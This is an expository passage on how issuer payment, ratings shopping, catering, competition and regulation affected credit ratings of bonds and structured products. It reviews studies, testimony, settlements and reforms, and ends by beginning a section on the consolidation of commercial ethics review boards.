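
The agency chose a smaller D for AAA than for AA. If the SDR for AAA was 30 percent, up to 70 percent of the deal could be rated AAA under the model.

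Griffin and Tang studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, comparing the AAA share that a rating agency's model allowed with the share that investors actually bought. They did not name the agency, but Griffin and colleagues later identified the model as S&P's. On average, the actual AAA share was 12.1 percentage points larger than the model allowed, and 84 percent of the departures from the model were upward.

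The agency departed most from the model on the deals that looked worst in it. In the bottom fifth of deals, the average AAA share was 42.6 percent under the model and 69.4 percent in the agency's actual ratings. In the top fifth, the actual share averaged 85.3 percent, and the agency added almost nothing to the model's figure. This pattern would make sense if arrangers expected close to a customary AAA share and the agency made up much of the shortfall.

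The agency also seems to have used the wrong value of D. In the published version of their paper, Griffin and Tang (2012) report that 91.2 percent of the AAA-rated CDOs issued before April 2007 met only the agency's standard for AA. In the draft, they estimated the effect at a further 2.7 percent of AAA and found that the practice largely stopped around 1 April 2007. After allowing for both departures, Griffin and Tang concluded that the average AAA tranche had only as much protection as a BBB rating required.

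An analyst could have had good reason to depart from S&P's main model, which covered defaults but not the timing of cash payments. The analyst might also reasonably have given credit for insurance, a cash reserve or an experienced manager. Griffin and Tang tested several of these explanations, and none accounted for the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later.

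Griffin and colleagues then asked whether an agency's adjustments depended on its rival. They had the detailed inputs of both Moody's and S&P for 716 CDOs. On the same deal, the agencies' estimates of default probability differed by an average of 30 percent, and their estimates of default correlation by 57 percent. Yet in the wider sample, among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave AAA to 96 percent by value.

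When Moody's model allowed a AAA tranche 10 points larger than S&P's model did, S&P adjusted its own result upward by about 7 points. In the reverse case, Moody's added about 3.5 points. The rival's model was fixed before either agency saw the deal, so the rating decision itself did not create the pressure.

However, S&P's ratings also moved towards Moody's model when Moody's was stricter, which competition for clients does not explain. Griffin and colleagues suggest that arrangers may have designed their tranches around Moody's model, since the final AAA shares were closer to that model's results than to those of S&P's model. S&P may also have had relevant information that its model omitted.

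Later downgrades support the less innocent explanation for the adjustments. A one-standard-deviation increase in S&P's adjustment almost doubled the odds of a more severe downgrade by S&P, and the same increase at Moody's raised the odds by 32 to 42 percent. S&P also downgraded deals further than Moody's did when it had initially judged their collateral riskier. Some of this may reflect S&P returning to its own model rather than new information about the bonds. But S&P should have kept the adjustments if it had good reasons for them.

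### Large issuers and valuable clients

If a rating agency caters to its clients, it should cater most to those it would be hurt most by losing. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) looks for signs of this in the prices of mortgage-backed securities. During the boom of 2004 to 2006, large issuers had to offer higher yields than small issuers on similar tranches, whether or not they were rated AAA. The prices of the large issuers' securities also fell further afterwards. Investors apparently suspected, correctly, that AAA ratings were less reliable for large issuers, but the higher yields did not fully protect them from the fall in prices.

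This does not show that the agencies favoured large issuers deliberately. Large issuers may have bought worse loans, and the agencies may have failed to notice. An issuer's total size is also only a rough guide to its importance to any one agency, because the issuer may send most of its work to another agency.

In *Structured Debt Ratings*, Efing and Hau (2015) addressed this by measuring how much business each issuer did with each agency over the 12 months around a deal. Between 1999 and 2011, Bank of America gave S&P 76 percent more of this business than it gave Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave them about the same amount. Such differences let Efing and Hau compare the ratings that the same issuer received from different agencies, so an issuer's general reputation or skill could not produce the result.

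The study converted each tranche's grade into the yield investors typically demanded for that grade, then averaged these yields across the deal. Its main sample had 672 deals and 1,404 pairings of a deal with an agency. When an issuer's business with an agency was one standard deviation larger, the agency's rating of the deal was better by 41 percent of the average, or about 4 basis points of yield. The effect was stronger for deals with many tranches, and more than twice as strong in 2004 to 2006 as in the years outside the boom and the crisis. The difference between periods fits the formal models, which predict that agencies cater more to issuers in good times.

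In a simpler comparison, tranches below AAA made up 33 percent of the average deal rated by Moody's, but only 25 percent of deals from the top 5 percent of its clients, even though the loans behind those clients' deals had a somewhat higher delinquency rate.

Better ratings could also be the cause of more business rather than its result. If Fitch's method happens to suit one bank's type of loan, the bank will get better ratings from Fitch and send it more deals, even if Fitch does the bank no favours. That would be shopping, which Efing and Hau cannot easily separate from catering because their measure includes business from the six months after a deal. Also, 620 of the 672 deals were European, so the study provides less evidence about American subprime mortgages than its date range suggests.

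Investors demanded higher yields from large issuers, but Griffin and colleagues found no sign that yields reflected how far an agency had departed from its model. These findings can be reconciled because investors could see which issuers were large but could not easily see the departures.

### Testimony, internal documents and settlements

Former employees described the pressure. According to WatersTechnology, Fons put "a large part of the blame" on the issuer-pays model and rating shopping. Eric Kolchinsky, who had run the Moody's team that rated CDOs of asset-backed securities, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he could refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker took it to another agency and still obtained two AAA ratings. Gary Witt, another former Moody's manager, told the commission that underwriters readily threatened to drop an agency to win an argument.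 Griffin and colleagues quote both Kolchinsky and Witt.

Fons gave his evidence at the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis* (2009). The committee also released internal papers, listed in House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Hearing*, including e-mails and a confidential October 2007 presentation to Moody's directors. In the presentation, chief executive Raymond McDaniel warned that bankers, issuers and investors constantly pressed their views on analysts, which sometimes improved ratings and sometimes made them worse.

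In 2011, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown" and noted that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006. It blamed faulty models and a lack of staff as well as pressure from paying clients and the pursuit of market share. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which reported the same year, published many more internal messages. In one, from 2004, an S&P employee complained of losing a large deal for the Japanese bank Mizuho to Moody's because S&P had demanded much more protection against losses. The message is good evidence of ratings shopping, and it also shows that S&P held to a stricter standard on that occasion and lost business as a result.

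In 2013 the US Justice Department sued S&P. Efing and Hau quote a July 2004 memorandum from the complaint, which proposed that managers responsible for commercial relationships with clients join discussions of rating criteria. S&P settled with the department and a group of states in 2015 for $1.375 billion. It did not admit breaking the law, but it acknowledged that its decisions about when to test and introduce updates to its CDO model had depended partly on how the updates would affect its relationships with issuers. Moody's settled in 2017 for about $864 million and acknowledged that it had rated some securities by a more lenient standard than its published one.

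Investigators chose these documents because they were damaging. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined more than two million e-mails, and Griffin and Tang remark that the evidence of mishandling consisted mainly of a few embarrassing ones. The most famous came from an analyst who thought her agency's model missed half of a deal's risk, and added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Such a message doesn't show how often analysts gave in to pressure, or whether the rating would have been different if an investor had paid for it. Testimony from former employees may have been shaped by knowing how badly the ratings had failed, and a company may settle a lawsuit just to avoid the risk of a trial.

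S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress that the SEC had found no evidence that the company had compromised its standards to please issuers. But the small number of incriminating e-mails is weak evidence of innocence. Analysts could negotiate by telephone, and if everyone understood that a banker could go to another agency, as Kolchinsky testified, nobody needed to write it down. The documents are most useful alongside the statistics, because Griffin and colleagues show that adjustments followed a rival's assumptions and the testimony describes how that could have happened.

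### The case that the models were simply wrong

The agencies' best defence is that they honestly underestimated how many loans would default together. A small error in that estimate can greatly affect a senior tranche.

The pool of 100 loans described earlier has a senior tranche that loses money only after 40 defaults. If each loan has a 20 percent chance of default and the loans default independently, the chance of more than 40 defaults is about one in a million. Now suppose that house prices have a 10 percent chance of falling nationally, and that each loan has a 56 percent chance of default if they fall and a 16 percent chance if they don't. The average chance of default is still 20 percent, but a national fall in house prices will almost certainly cause more than 40 defaults, so the senior tranche now has about a 10 percent chance of a loss.

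Benmelech and Dlugosz give a formula for the correlation between any two defaults in a model like this one. It is the variance of the default probability divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average probability. Here the correlation is 0.0144 ÷ 0.16, or 0.09. An analyst who estimates the average loan's risk perfectly but assumes a correlation of zero instead of 0.09 will understate the senior tranche's risk by a factor of tens of thousands.

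The same mistake is worse for a CDO made of mezzanine tranches. In the example, 40 defaults wipe out a pool's mezzanine tranche. A national fall in house prices would do this to nearly every pool at once, leaving almost nothing to back the CDO's AAA notes. Real CDOs were similarly exposed. On average, 70 percent of the assets in the CDOs that Benmelech and Dlugosz studied were residential mortgage or home equity securities, and about 75 percent of the assets dated from 2005 or 2006.

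Barnett-Hart's *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown* (2009), an undergraduate thesis that studied 735 of these CDOs, also attributed their poor performance mainly to low-quality housing assets from 2006 and 2007. It found that the choice of underwriter mattered too, and that the agencies had relied too heavily on models with imprecise inputs.

Many people with no rating to sell made the same mistake. By October 2008 Citigroup had written down $34 billion on CDOs of asset-backed securities and Merrill Lynch $26 billion. Such banks knew how arrangers obtained ratings, and they probably would not have kept so many of the notes if they had thought the ratings worthless. Some, though, may have kept them because AAA assets required less capital or because their traders' bonuses depended on short-term profits. Ratings had also failed in a similar way in 2002 and 2003, when the agencies sharply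 downgraded CDOs of high-yield corporate bonds, apparently because their models had underestimated how badly those bonds would do in a recession.

Adelson (2007), in *The Role of the Credit Rating Agencies in the Structured Finance Market*, defended the agencies before a House subcommittee, although he had earlier accused issuers of shopping for ratings. He argued that most of the agencies' conflicts of interest were the same as those of a publisher who depends on advertisers, and that they could be managed the same way. He also thought the evidence in spring 2007 had been too weak to justify earlier downgrades. The comparison with publishers is rather generous, because a newspaper usually has many advertisers and seldom reviews their products for a fee, whereas a few banks arranged a large share of structured deals and paid for the ratings.

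### How much payment and choice can explain

Catering made the AAA tranches too large, but smaller ones would often have failed as well. AAA notes usually made up 70 to 85 percent of a structured deal. Without S&P's average adjustment of 12 points, AAA notes would still have made up roughly 60 to 70 percent. In September 2008 a market index valued BBB mortgage securities from the second half of 2006 at about 5 cents on the dollar, and A-rated ones at about 9 cents. Prices in a panic may be too low, but a CDO full of such securities could not have repaid AAA notes equal to 60 percent of its assets, or even 30 percent. These CDOs failed mostly because the underlying mortgage securities were rated too highly and the agencies assumed they would not all fail together.

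The conflict of interest could still have mattered, because the rating agencies wrote the models themselves. S&P acknowledged in its settlement that client relationships had affected when it updated one of its models. Moody's changed its method for many structured products in 2004. Arturo Cifuentes, whom Benmelech and Dlugosz cite, made a rough estimate that the new assumptions were more relaxed than the old ones, but he did not consider it conclusive. An agency may also profit from an unintentional error. If two agencies make honest mistakes in opposite directions, arrangers will take their deals to the more lenient one, so only the stricter agency will have a commercial reason to look for faults in its own model.

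Benmelech and Dlugosz found correlations of 0.96 or more between the three agencies' ratings of the same tranches. Honest analysts using similar data would tend to agree, but so would agencies that had each loosened their standards to match the others. The number of ratings on a tranche is therefore weak evidence of whether they were independent.

Shopping that left only one published rating was a minor cause. Catering on individual CDOs was probably common and large enough to change many grades, but nearly all the direct evidence on departures from the models comes from CDOs, not the far more numerous mortgage securities beneath them. The models also underestimated joint defaults, which did more damage than either shopping or catering, and nobody has measured how much of that error the agencies would have corrected if issuers had not been paying them. A better estimate would require comparing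 ratings of similar debt by agencies with different sources of income.

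## What happened to ratings when payment, competition or rules changed

The studies of deals made before 2008 had to allow for other differences between the deals, such as worse loans from large clients. Comparing two agencies when a change affects only one of them largely avoids this problem, because both rate the same bonds in the same economy.

Suppose agency A starts charging issuers, and its average rating rises by 0.5 notches over the next few years. Borrowers may simply have become safer. But suppose agency B, whose fees did not change, raised its ratings of the same bonds by only 0.2 notches. Safer borrowers can explain 0.2 notches of A's rise, and the other 0.3 probably come from something that happened only to A. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate:

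effect of the change = (A's rise) − (B's rise)

The estimate is valid only if the two agencies' ratings would otherwise have moved together. If A also adopted a new rating method that year, the method might account for the 0.3 notches. Higher ratings are also not necessarily less accurate, and a researcher has to check which bonds later defaulted to find out whether they were.

### When S&P began charging companies

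Moody's began charging companies for bond ratings in 1970, while S&P, the other main agency, charged investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bond a higher rating than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

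S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20 percent of a rating category, which cut the issuer's interest by roughly 10 basis points, or $51,000 a year. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had merely decided that it was too strict compared with Moody's, its other ratings should have risen too.

The agencies may still have been honest when they gave higher ratings. A company that hires an agency has more reason to show it unpublished accounts and forecasts, and some of what the agency learns will be good news. Evidence from the period when the agencies adopted issuer fees supports this. Optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher profits later, and after the switch these agencies became better at predicting default, relative to agencies that investors paid. Issuer fees probably raised ratings in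 the 1970s, but it is much less clear that they made ratings less accurate. Better information could have improved most ratings while deference to valuable clients inflated some.

### An agency that investors paid

For more recent years, researchers have compared S&P with Egan-Jones, a small US agency that charged investors for its ratings. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* (Badoer, Demiroglu and James, 2019) uses Egan-Jones because its rating scale and definitions matched S&P's. If both agencies were honest, neither should have been wrong much more often than the other when they disagreed.

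Companies that S&P rated above Egan-Jones defaulted more often than other companies with the same S&P rating. Companies that Egan-Jones rated above S&P defaulted about as often as those on which the two agreed. S&P was more likely to give the higher rating when a company issued bonds frequently, or when the company's rating was near the boundary between investment grade and junk. When S&P's rating started out higher, S&P tended to move towards Egan-Jones's rating later, but Egan-Jones did not move towards S&P in the same way.

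These comparisons can't isolate the effect of payment, because a small agency with little access to company managers differs from S&P in many other respects. Badoer and colleagues therefore added a test based on brokerage closures and mergers, which cause some companies to lose an analyst who published forecasts about them, for reasons unrelated to the companies' own finances. With fewer independent forecasts, an inflated rating is harder to detect. S&P became considerably more likely to rate the affected companies above Egan-Jones, compared with companies that had the same pair of ratings but kept their analysts. The 1/n condition predicts this result when the chance of exposure falls and the fees stay the same.

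Investors partly discounted S&P's higher ratings, demanding higher yields when S&P's rating was above Egan-Jones's. Some companies with favourable S&P ratings avoided these higher yields by borrowing from lenders who knew them well instead of selling bonds. Christopher James, one of the paper's three authors, had been a paid expert for S&P in litigation over structured products, which is unlikely to have biased the paper against the agency.

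Investor-paid agencies also have clients to please. An investor who already owns a bond loses money if an agency downgrades it, and an insurer may want a high rating for regulatory reasons. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) presents preliminary evidence that investor-paid ratings lean towards the client's position, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors. Clients' interests are more likely to partly cancel out when an agency has many subscribers rather than a few large ones, because some will own a bond while others are considering buying it.

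### Would ending issuer fees make ratings more accurate?

*Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) accepts that issuer fees led agencies to inflate ratings but argues that ending the fees would not fix the problem. An agency with no reason to inflate its ratings may still lack the skill to produce accurate ones. Lucas tests this on the two years from July 2007 to June 2009, when the market for new subprime mortgage bonds had collapsed. Banks sold $509 billion of these bonds in 2006, $27 billion in the second half of 2007 and almost none afterwards, so S&P could no longer win new subprime business by keeping its old ratings high.

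S&P nevertheless kept many of these ratings high. In April 2008, analysts at the Swiss bank UBS predicted that 292 of 400 subprime bonds in a group of market indices would lose at least some principal. S&P still rated 96 of the 292 investment grade, including 24 at AAA. Three months later UBS predicted that 257 bonds would lose all their principal, and all of them eventually did. S&P rated 39 of them investment grade when UBS made that prediction. Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts had become poor at judging credit because issuer fees and rating-based regulation had let the agency make money for decades without doing it well.

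The ratings were wrong, but S&P may have had other reasons to keep them. The banks that had arranged subprime deals still bought ratings for other kinds of debt. A mass downgrade would have looked like an admission of error when lawsuits were likely, and it could have forced regulated investors to sell into a collapsing market. Agencies also try to avoid frequent rating changes, so ratings tend to adjust more slowly than market prices. S&P had downgraded 219 of the bonds in the indices by April 2008, though often not far enough.

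Even if poor skill was the whole explanation, two years without new fees is a weak test of a different business model, because S&P still had the staff and methods it had built up while issuers paid it. Lucas argues that issuer fees caused the decline in skill, so an agency that relied on investors for its income might eventually recover it. His evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that a ban on issuer fees would not improve ratings quickly. He also finds that Fitch gave subprime bonds the lowest and most accurate ratings of the big agencies, although issuers paid Fitch too, so skill evidently varied for reasons other than payment.

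Lucas would let agencies keep charging issuers but require them to balance that income with credit research that investors pay for. Investors would presumably stop buying research that proved useless. But an agency could still sell good research to investors and lenient ratings to issuers unless somebody compared the two.

### Fitch's growth and the dispute over competition

Politicians and investors had long called for more competition among rating agencies, and the growth of Fitch let researchers study the effects of competition. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 percent in one large group of transport companies.

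In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used the uneven growth in Fitch's market share to examine how Moody's and S&P responded to competition. Where Fitch's share grew by one standard deviation, or about 14 percentage points, the two agencies' company ratings rose by an average of 0.19 notches, equivalent to about one company in five gaining a notch. With stricter controls for each company's finances, the estimate fell to about one in nine. For individual bonds, it was one in 17.

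The loss of accuracy looks more serious. In industries where Fitch had a small share, companies with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with investment-grade ratings. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Ratings also became less closely related to bonds' market yields.

Ratings shopping can't easily explain these results, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every US corporate bond, whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think it more likely that competition reduced the future profits from a good reputation, so the agencies had less reason to protect theirs. Bolton and colleagues' model includes this effect and an opposing one from lower fees.

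But Fitch chose where to expand, so this is a weaker natural experiment than S&P's switch to issuer fees. Becker and Milbourn compared each industry with itself over time, so permanent differences between industries can't explain their results. They also checked that Fitch had not expanded mainly where profits or borrowing were growing, and that ordinary accounting figures predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong. They obtained similar results when they replaced Fitch's actual share in each industry with a forecast based only on its 1995 share.

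*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) disputes that competition from Fitch raised ratings. It found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after controlling for industry effects that researchers cannot observe directly. For example, if retailers became safer in ways their accounts did not show, and Fitch happened to expand in retail in the same years, ratings and Fitch's share would rise together even if neither affected the other. Such effects could explain the higher ratings, but they don't explain why ratings became worse at predicting default.

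Hung, Kraft and colleagues (2019), in *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards*, describe the American evidence as inconclusive. Using data from 27 developed countries, they found that Moody's and S&P rated companies more strictly where the two agencies had larger market shares. Their best test concerns Japan, where the local agency JCR gained official US recognition in 2007. A new American law had made this recognition possible, so it was not caused by how strictly Moody's and S&P rated companies in Japan. The two agencies then lost market share in Japan and became more lenient towards Japanese companies, compared with companies elsewhere in the Asia-Pacific region.

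Strict ratings may be inaccurate too. By 2016, US companies were rated 2.6 notches lower than similar companies had been in 1994, although fewer were defaulting. Companies with unexpectedly low ratings later borrowed less. Agencies with a lot of market power may therefore be too harsh, which would hurt borrowers.

The effect of competition also depends on who the new competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that between 2000 and 2016, Moody's and S&P gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after another rival, DBRS, did. Becker and Milbourn cite research showing that insurance companies' ratings became more informative when S&P entered a market that previously had only one agency. Competition probably lowered standards somewhat in corporate bonds, although the size of the effect is uncertain, and this evidence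 gives little reason to think that adding more issuer-paid agencies would raise them.

### Moody's after its separation from Dun & Bradstreet

Dun & Bradstreet spun off Moody's as a separate listed company in October 2000, while S&P remained part of the publisher McGraw-Hill. *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of new corporate bonds before and after the spin-off.

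| Period | New bonds | Moody's rating compared with S&P's |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–1999 | 5,722 | 0.30 notches lower |
| 2001–2005 | 2,783 | 0.29 notches higher |

Moody's therefore became about 0.6 notches more lenient relative to S&P. Kedia and colleagues found no sign that S&P's standards had changed, and the shift was already visible when they compared only 1999 with 2001. Moody's also became more lenient relative to Fitch. Large issuers and companies just below the next grade up received relatively tough ratings from Moody's before the separation and relatively favourable ones afterwards.

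Issuers had paid Moody's for 30 years by then, so issuer fees alone cannot explain the shift. Moody's had already belonged to a listed company, Dun & Bradstreet, but once it had its own shares, their price depended much more directly on rating fees, and the company could reward its managers with shares and options. Former employees told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the culture changed and that revenue and market share became more important. Managers with more to gain from this year's profits may be more willing to risk the agency's reputation.

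A reviewer's ownership can also give it a financial reason to favour particular clients, even those that pay it very little. Berkshire Hathaway and another investment company, Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5 percent of Moody's between 2001 and 2010. Zhou (2015) found that Moody's rated bonds more favourably than S&P did when these two shareholders had important investments in the companies that issued them, and that the difference grew with the size and length of the investment.

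### Shopping for corporate bond ratings

Kronlund (2020), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, found evidence of shopping even though both main agencies rate nearly every corporate bond. Some agencies are consistently more generous than others towards a particular company, and that company's new bonds were more likely to be rated by those agencies. The pattern was strongest for bonds with only one rating and for complex bonds, as Skreta and Veldkamp's model predicts.

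Issuers also often delayed a less favourable rating until after they had sold the bond. This helps reconcile Kronlund's findings with the nearly complete coverage by Moody's and S&P. A researcher looking at the bond a year later may see both ratings, although the first buyers saw only the better one. Issuers could still shop for ratings in this way under a disclosure rule that only required every rating to appear eventually.

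Bonds with upwardly biased ratings were more likely to be downgraded and to default, but investors accounted for the bias when pricing them. A regulator who uses the rating to calculate how much capital an insurer needs may not adjust for the bias.

### The assignment board that the SEC never created

In 2010, Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker proposed an amendment to the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the crisis, to stop issuers of structured products from choosing their rating agency. The Senate passed it. According to HousingWire's *Dodd bill amendment will assign credit rating agencies deals*, issuers would submit their products to a board under the SEC, which would assign an agency at random. Agencies would no longer be able to win work by hinting at a generous rating.

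Congress weakened the proposal before the bill became law. Section 939F of the Act, as printed in the U.S. Code (2010), gave the SEC 24 months to report on the proposal. After that, the SEC "shall" set up a system that stops the issuer from choosing the agency for the initial rating, and it must use the Senate's design unless it finds that another system would serve investors better. But the same sentence qualifies that duty with the words "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", and the section sets no deadline for the rule.

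It is debatable whether the law required the SEC to create the board. Brookings' *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete* says the SEC had to do so if it recommended no other business model. Carrier Management (2013), an insurance trade publication, said the law let the SEC act as it saw fit. Even Franken, in a July 2013 Senate speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2013), said the provision had given the SEC "the authority to issue rules".

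The SEC delivered its report in December 2012, about five months late. According to the law firm Orrick, the report compared an assignment system with two alternatives: changes to an existing data-sharing rule and new ways of paying agencies. It recommended only a roundtable, which the SEC held in May 2013 with more than 25 experts. Wicker told the meeting it was time to move beyond studies. Brookings reports that the SEC has taken no further action since 2013. A 2019 letter to the SEC's chairman (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Senator Warren to SEC*, 2019) did not lead the agency to create the board.

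The SEC's report raised several difficulties. Issuers could still hire additional agencies and advertise the most favourable rating next to the assigned one. Some agencies might refuse to join the system. A board that wanted to give more work to accurate agencies would need a way to measure accuracy, which is hard when defaults are rare and may come years after the rating. Comparing agencies with one another might lead them to copy each other to avoid standing out. But if the board ignored accuracy, a careless agency would receive as much work as a good one.

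None of these difficulties seems fatal. The board could have started with a single type of security and let investors compare the assigned ratings with the ones issuers had bought. Because agencies would have been assigned to deals at random, this would also have been a fair test of how much issuers' choice of agency affects ratings. Random assignment has been properly tested with pollution auditors but never with credit rating agencies, so the SEC's inaction is not evidence that the idea would have failed.

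The provision is still in force. PolicyRisk, a website that reproduces federal law, includes it in an edition of the US Code from the Congress that began in 2025.

### Data for rival agencies

Since 2010, the data-sharing rule in the SEC's report, Rule 17g-5, has required arrangers of structured products to share the information they give the agency they hire. They must put it on a protected website, where other recognised agencies can use it to publish their own ratings without being hired. Before the rule, an arranger could prevent such ratings by withholding the details of the loans. Arrangers can still choose and pay their agency, but the rule makes an inflated rating easier to expose.

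The rule's weakness is that nobody pays the rival agency. Analysing a pool of loans is expensive, and an agency that publicly criticises a deal may annoy an arranger it hopes to work for later. An agency that looks at ten or more deals in a year must rate at least a tenth of them, a requirement meant to stop agencies from just browsing their competitors' work. The rule has produced few unsolicited ratings. Access to data may work better if someone also pays a second reviewer to use it.

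### Two ratings and rotation in Europe

The European Union went further in 2013 with rules that require an issuer of a structured product to obtain and disclose ratings from at least two independent agencies. An issuer that plans to hire two or more agencies must consider including one with no more than 10 percent of the market. Agencies must also send their ratings, except those paid for by investors, to the EU's markets regulator, which publishes them on a central platform.

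The rules also introduced rotation, but only for re-securitisations, such as CDOs made from existing tranches. An agency can rate new re-securitisations from the same originator for up to four years, and must then stop for as long as its contract lasted. Rotation limits how much future business an agency can lose by being strict. The European Commission had proposed it for a much wider range of ratings. Few banks issued re-securitisations after the crisis, so the narrower rule has applied to few deals.

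In *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025) examined 12,469 tranches of European asset-backed securities issued between 1998 and 2018. They checked whether investors demanded higher yields on tranches with few published ratings, which would be a sign that they suspected shopping, or on tranches that every agency had rated identically, which would be a sign that they suspected catering.

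After the reforms, investors no longer treated identical ratings as a sign of risk, but they continued to demand higher returns on tranches with fewer ratings, which suggests that they still suspected shopping. The two-rating rule allows shopping because an issuer can consult three agencies and publish the best two ratings. If an honest reviewer wrongly passes 20 percent of dangerous products, as assumed earlier, two assigned reviewers would both pass a dangerous product 4 percent of the time. If the issuer could choose the best two of three reviews, the product would get two passes about 10 percent of the time. The rule still helps, because the product would get through 49 percent of the time if one pass out of three were enough.

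Karimov and colleagues caution that they cannot separate the effects of the rules from those of the crisis. Investors had just lost heavily on highly rated securities, and agencies knew regulators and journalists were watching them. Many European tranches already had two ratings before the law required them, so the rule may have changed little. The study also has no comparison group of similar securities exposed to the crisis but not the reforms.

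In a smaller American study that Karimov and colleagues cite, Owlett and Yu examined 622 CDO tranches and also found that catering declined after the crisis while shopping continued. The United States had reformed its agencies too, but it had no general two-rating rule for structured products. The comparison is rough, but the similar result makes it more likely that the crisis, or reforms common to both places, reduced the signs of catering.

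Both studies are further limited if they rely on yields, because yields reflect what investors believed rather than what agencies did. Griffin and colleagues found that before 2008 investors demanded extra yield on CDOs with a single rating, even though those CDOs later performed better. Karimov and colleagues found that buyers of AAA tranches still relied heavily on the rating after the reforms, so yields on those tranches may be a poor guide to hidden problems.

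### Ratings in 2025 and 2026

Issuers still choose and pay their agencies for most structured products, but they now have more agencies to choose from. Newer firms have taken much of the market for US mortgage securities without a government guarantee, mainly from the three traditional agencies. Bancroft (2026), in *Fitch Retains Lead in ABS Ratings, Moves Up in MBS*, reported that Fitch began 2026 as the leading agency in that market, having overtaken Kroll, which was founded after the crisis. Regulators supervise the agencies more closely than they did before 2008. The SEC examines every recognised agency each year, and its *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* page lists the latest staff report, from April 2026.

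Financial regulation also relies less on ratings than it once did. According to Lucas, US bank rules no longer use them, and insurance regulators no longer use them for mortgage-backed securities. If Opp, Opp and Harris are right, this change should reduce the demand for uninformative high ratings. But state regulators still rely on ratings to decide how much capital insurers must hold against many other kinds of debt.

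Insurers have been buying more of this debt in private deals. It often has a private letter rating, which the agency gives to the issuer and selected investors but does not publish. The issuer usually chooses and pays the agency, and the insurer benefits from a high rating because it can then hold less capital. Outsiders can't compare the rating with a rival's or easily check it against later defaults, so the agency's reputation is a weak safeguard.

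Credit analysts at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their rules, compared private ratings with their own assessments of the same securities. The private ratings were more than two notches higher on average. Securities with both assessments may not be typical, and the NAIC's analysts could have been too strict. The NAIC nevertheless adopted a procedure, due to begin in 2026, that lets its analysts challenge a rating they consider wrong by at least three notches. Under this procedure, the issuer can still choose and pay the agency, but the rating no longer automatically determines how much capital an insurer must hold against the security.

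## Commercial ethics boards: undercover tests, inspections and interviews

Researchers could check credit ratings against later defaults, but they have no comparable record for ethics boards. Harm to volunteers is a poor measure of a board's decisions, because most people come through even a badly planned trial unharmed and a few are harmed in well-planned ones. Nobody can see what a stricter board would have changed. The evidence on commercial institutional review boards (IRBs) comes mostly from one undercover test, government inspections, and interviews with people who have worked in the industry or studied it.

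### From many boards to two companies

GAO's 2023 report classed a US board as independent if it had no tie to any organisation that conducts or sponsors research. Most independent boards are commercial IRBs, but non-profits can also qualify. Only 47 of about 2,300 active boards were independent in April 2021, yet they reviewed nearly half of the drug research that GAO counted.

| Type of board | Share of drug research reviewed, 2012 | Share in 2021 |
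|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25% | 48% |
| University | 56% | 42% |
| Hospital or health care organisation | 15% | 7% |

The pandemic may have exaggerated the change, because universities and hospitals stopped much of their other research in 2020 and 2021. Investigators supply these data voluntarily, and the figures leave out medical devices. But the trend began well before the pandemic, and when GAO counted by drug application, the independent boards' share rose similarly, from 28 to 53 percent.

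Drug companies' spending on trials had grown faster than the government's since the 1980s, and the companies wanted quick answers. Two independent boards told GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards at research institutions took about 18 weeks. Regulators also made outside boards more attractive. From 2009 the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees research that the health department funds, made clear that it would not hold an institution responsible for an outside board's mistakes.

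The rules that require one board for a study at several sites do not favour commercial boards explicitly. But two of the experts and two of the outside organisations that GAO interviewed thought sponsors and institutions were more likely to pick commercial boards, which generally had more experience of working with many sites. The rules also raise the cost of a bad decision. If five hospitals each have their own board, and each board has an independent 20 percent chance of missing a serious flaw, all five will miss it about three times in 10,000. A single board will miss it one time in five, and its mistake will reach every US site. (One hospital's objection would not have stopped the others under the old system, but it might have alerted them.)

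Meanwhile the number of companies fell. WCG began in 2012 as a merger of two commercial boards, Western and Copernicus, and has since bought four more. Advarra began in 2017 as a merger of Chesapeake and Schulman, which had already bought six boards between them, and has since bought another three. Together the two companies combined 17 once separate boards. In 2021 they reviewed 92 percent of the drug research that went to independent boards. That was about 44 percent of all the drug research in GAO's data, slightly more than all university boards combined reviewed.

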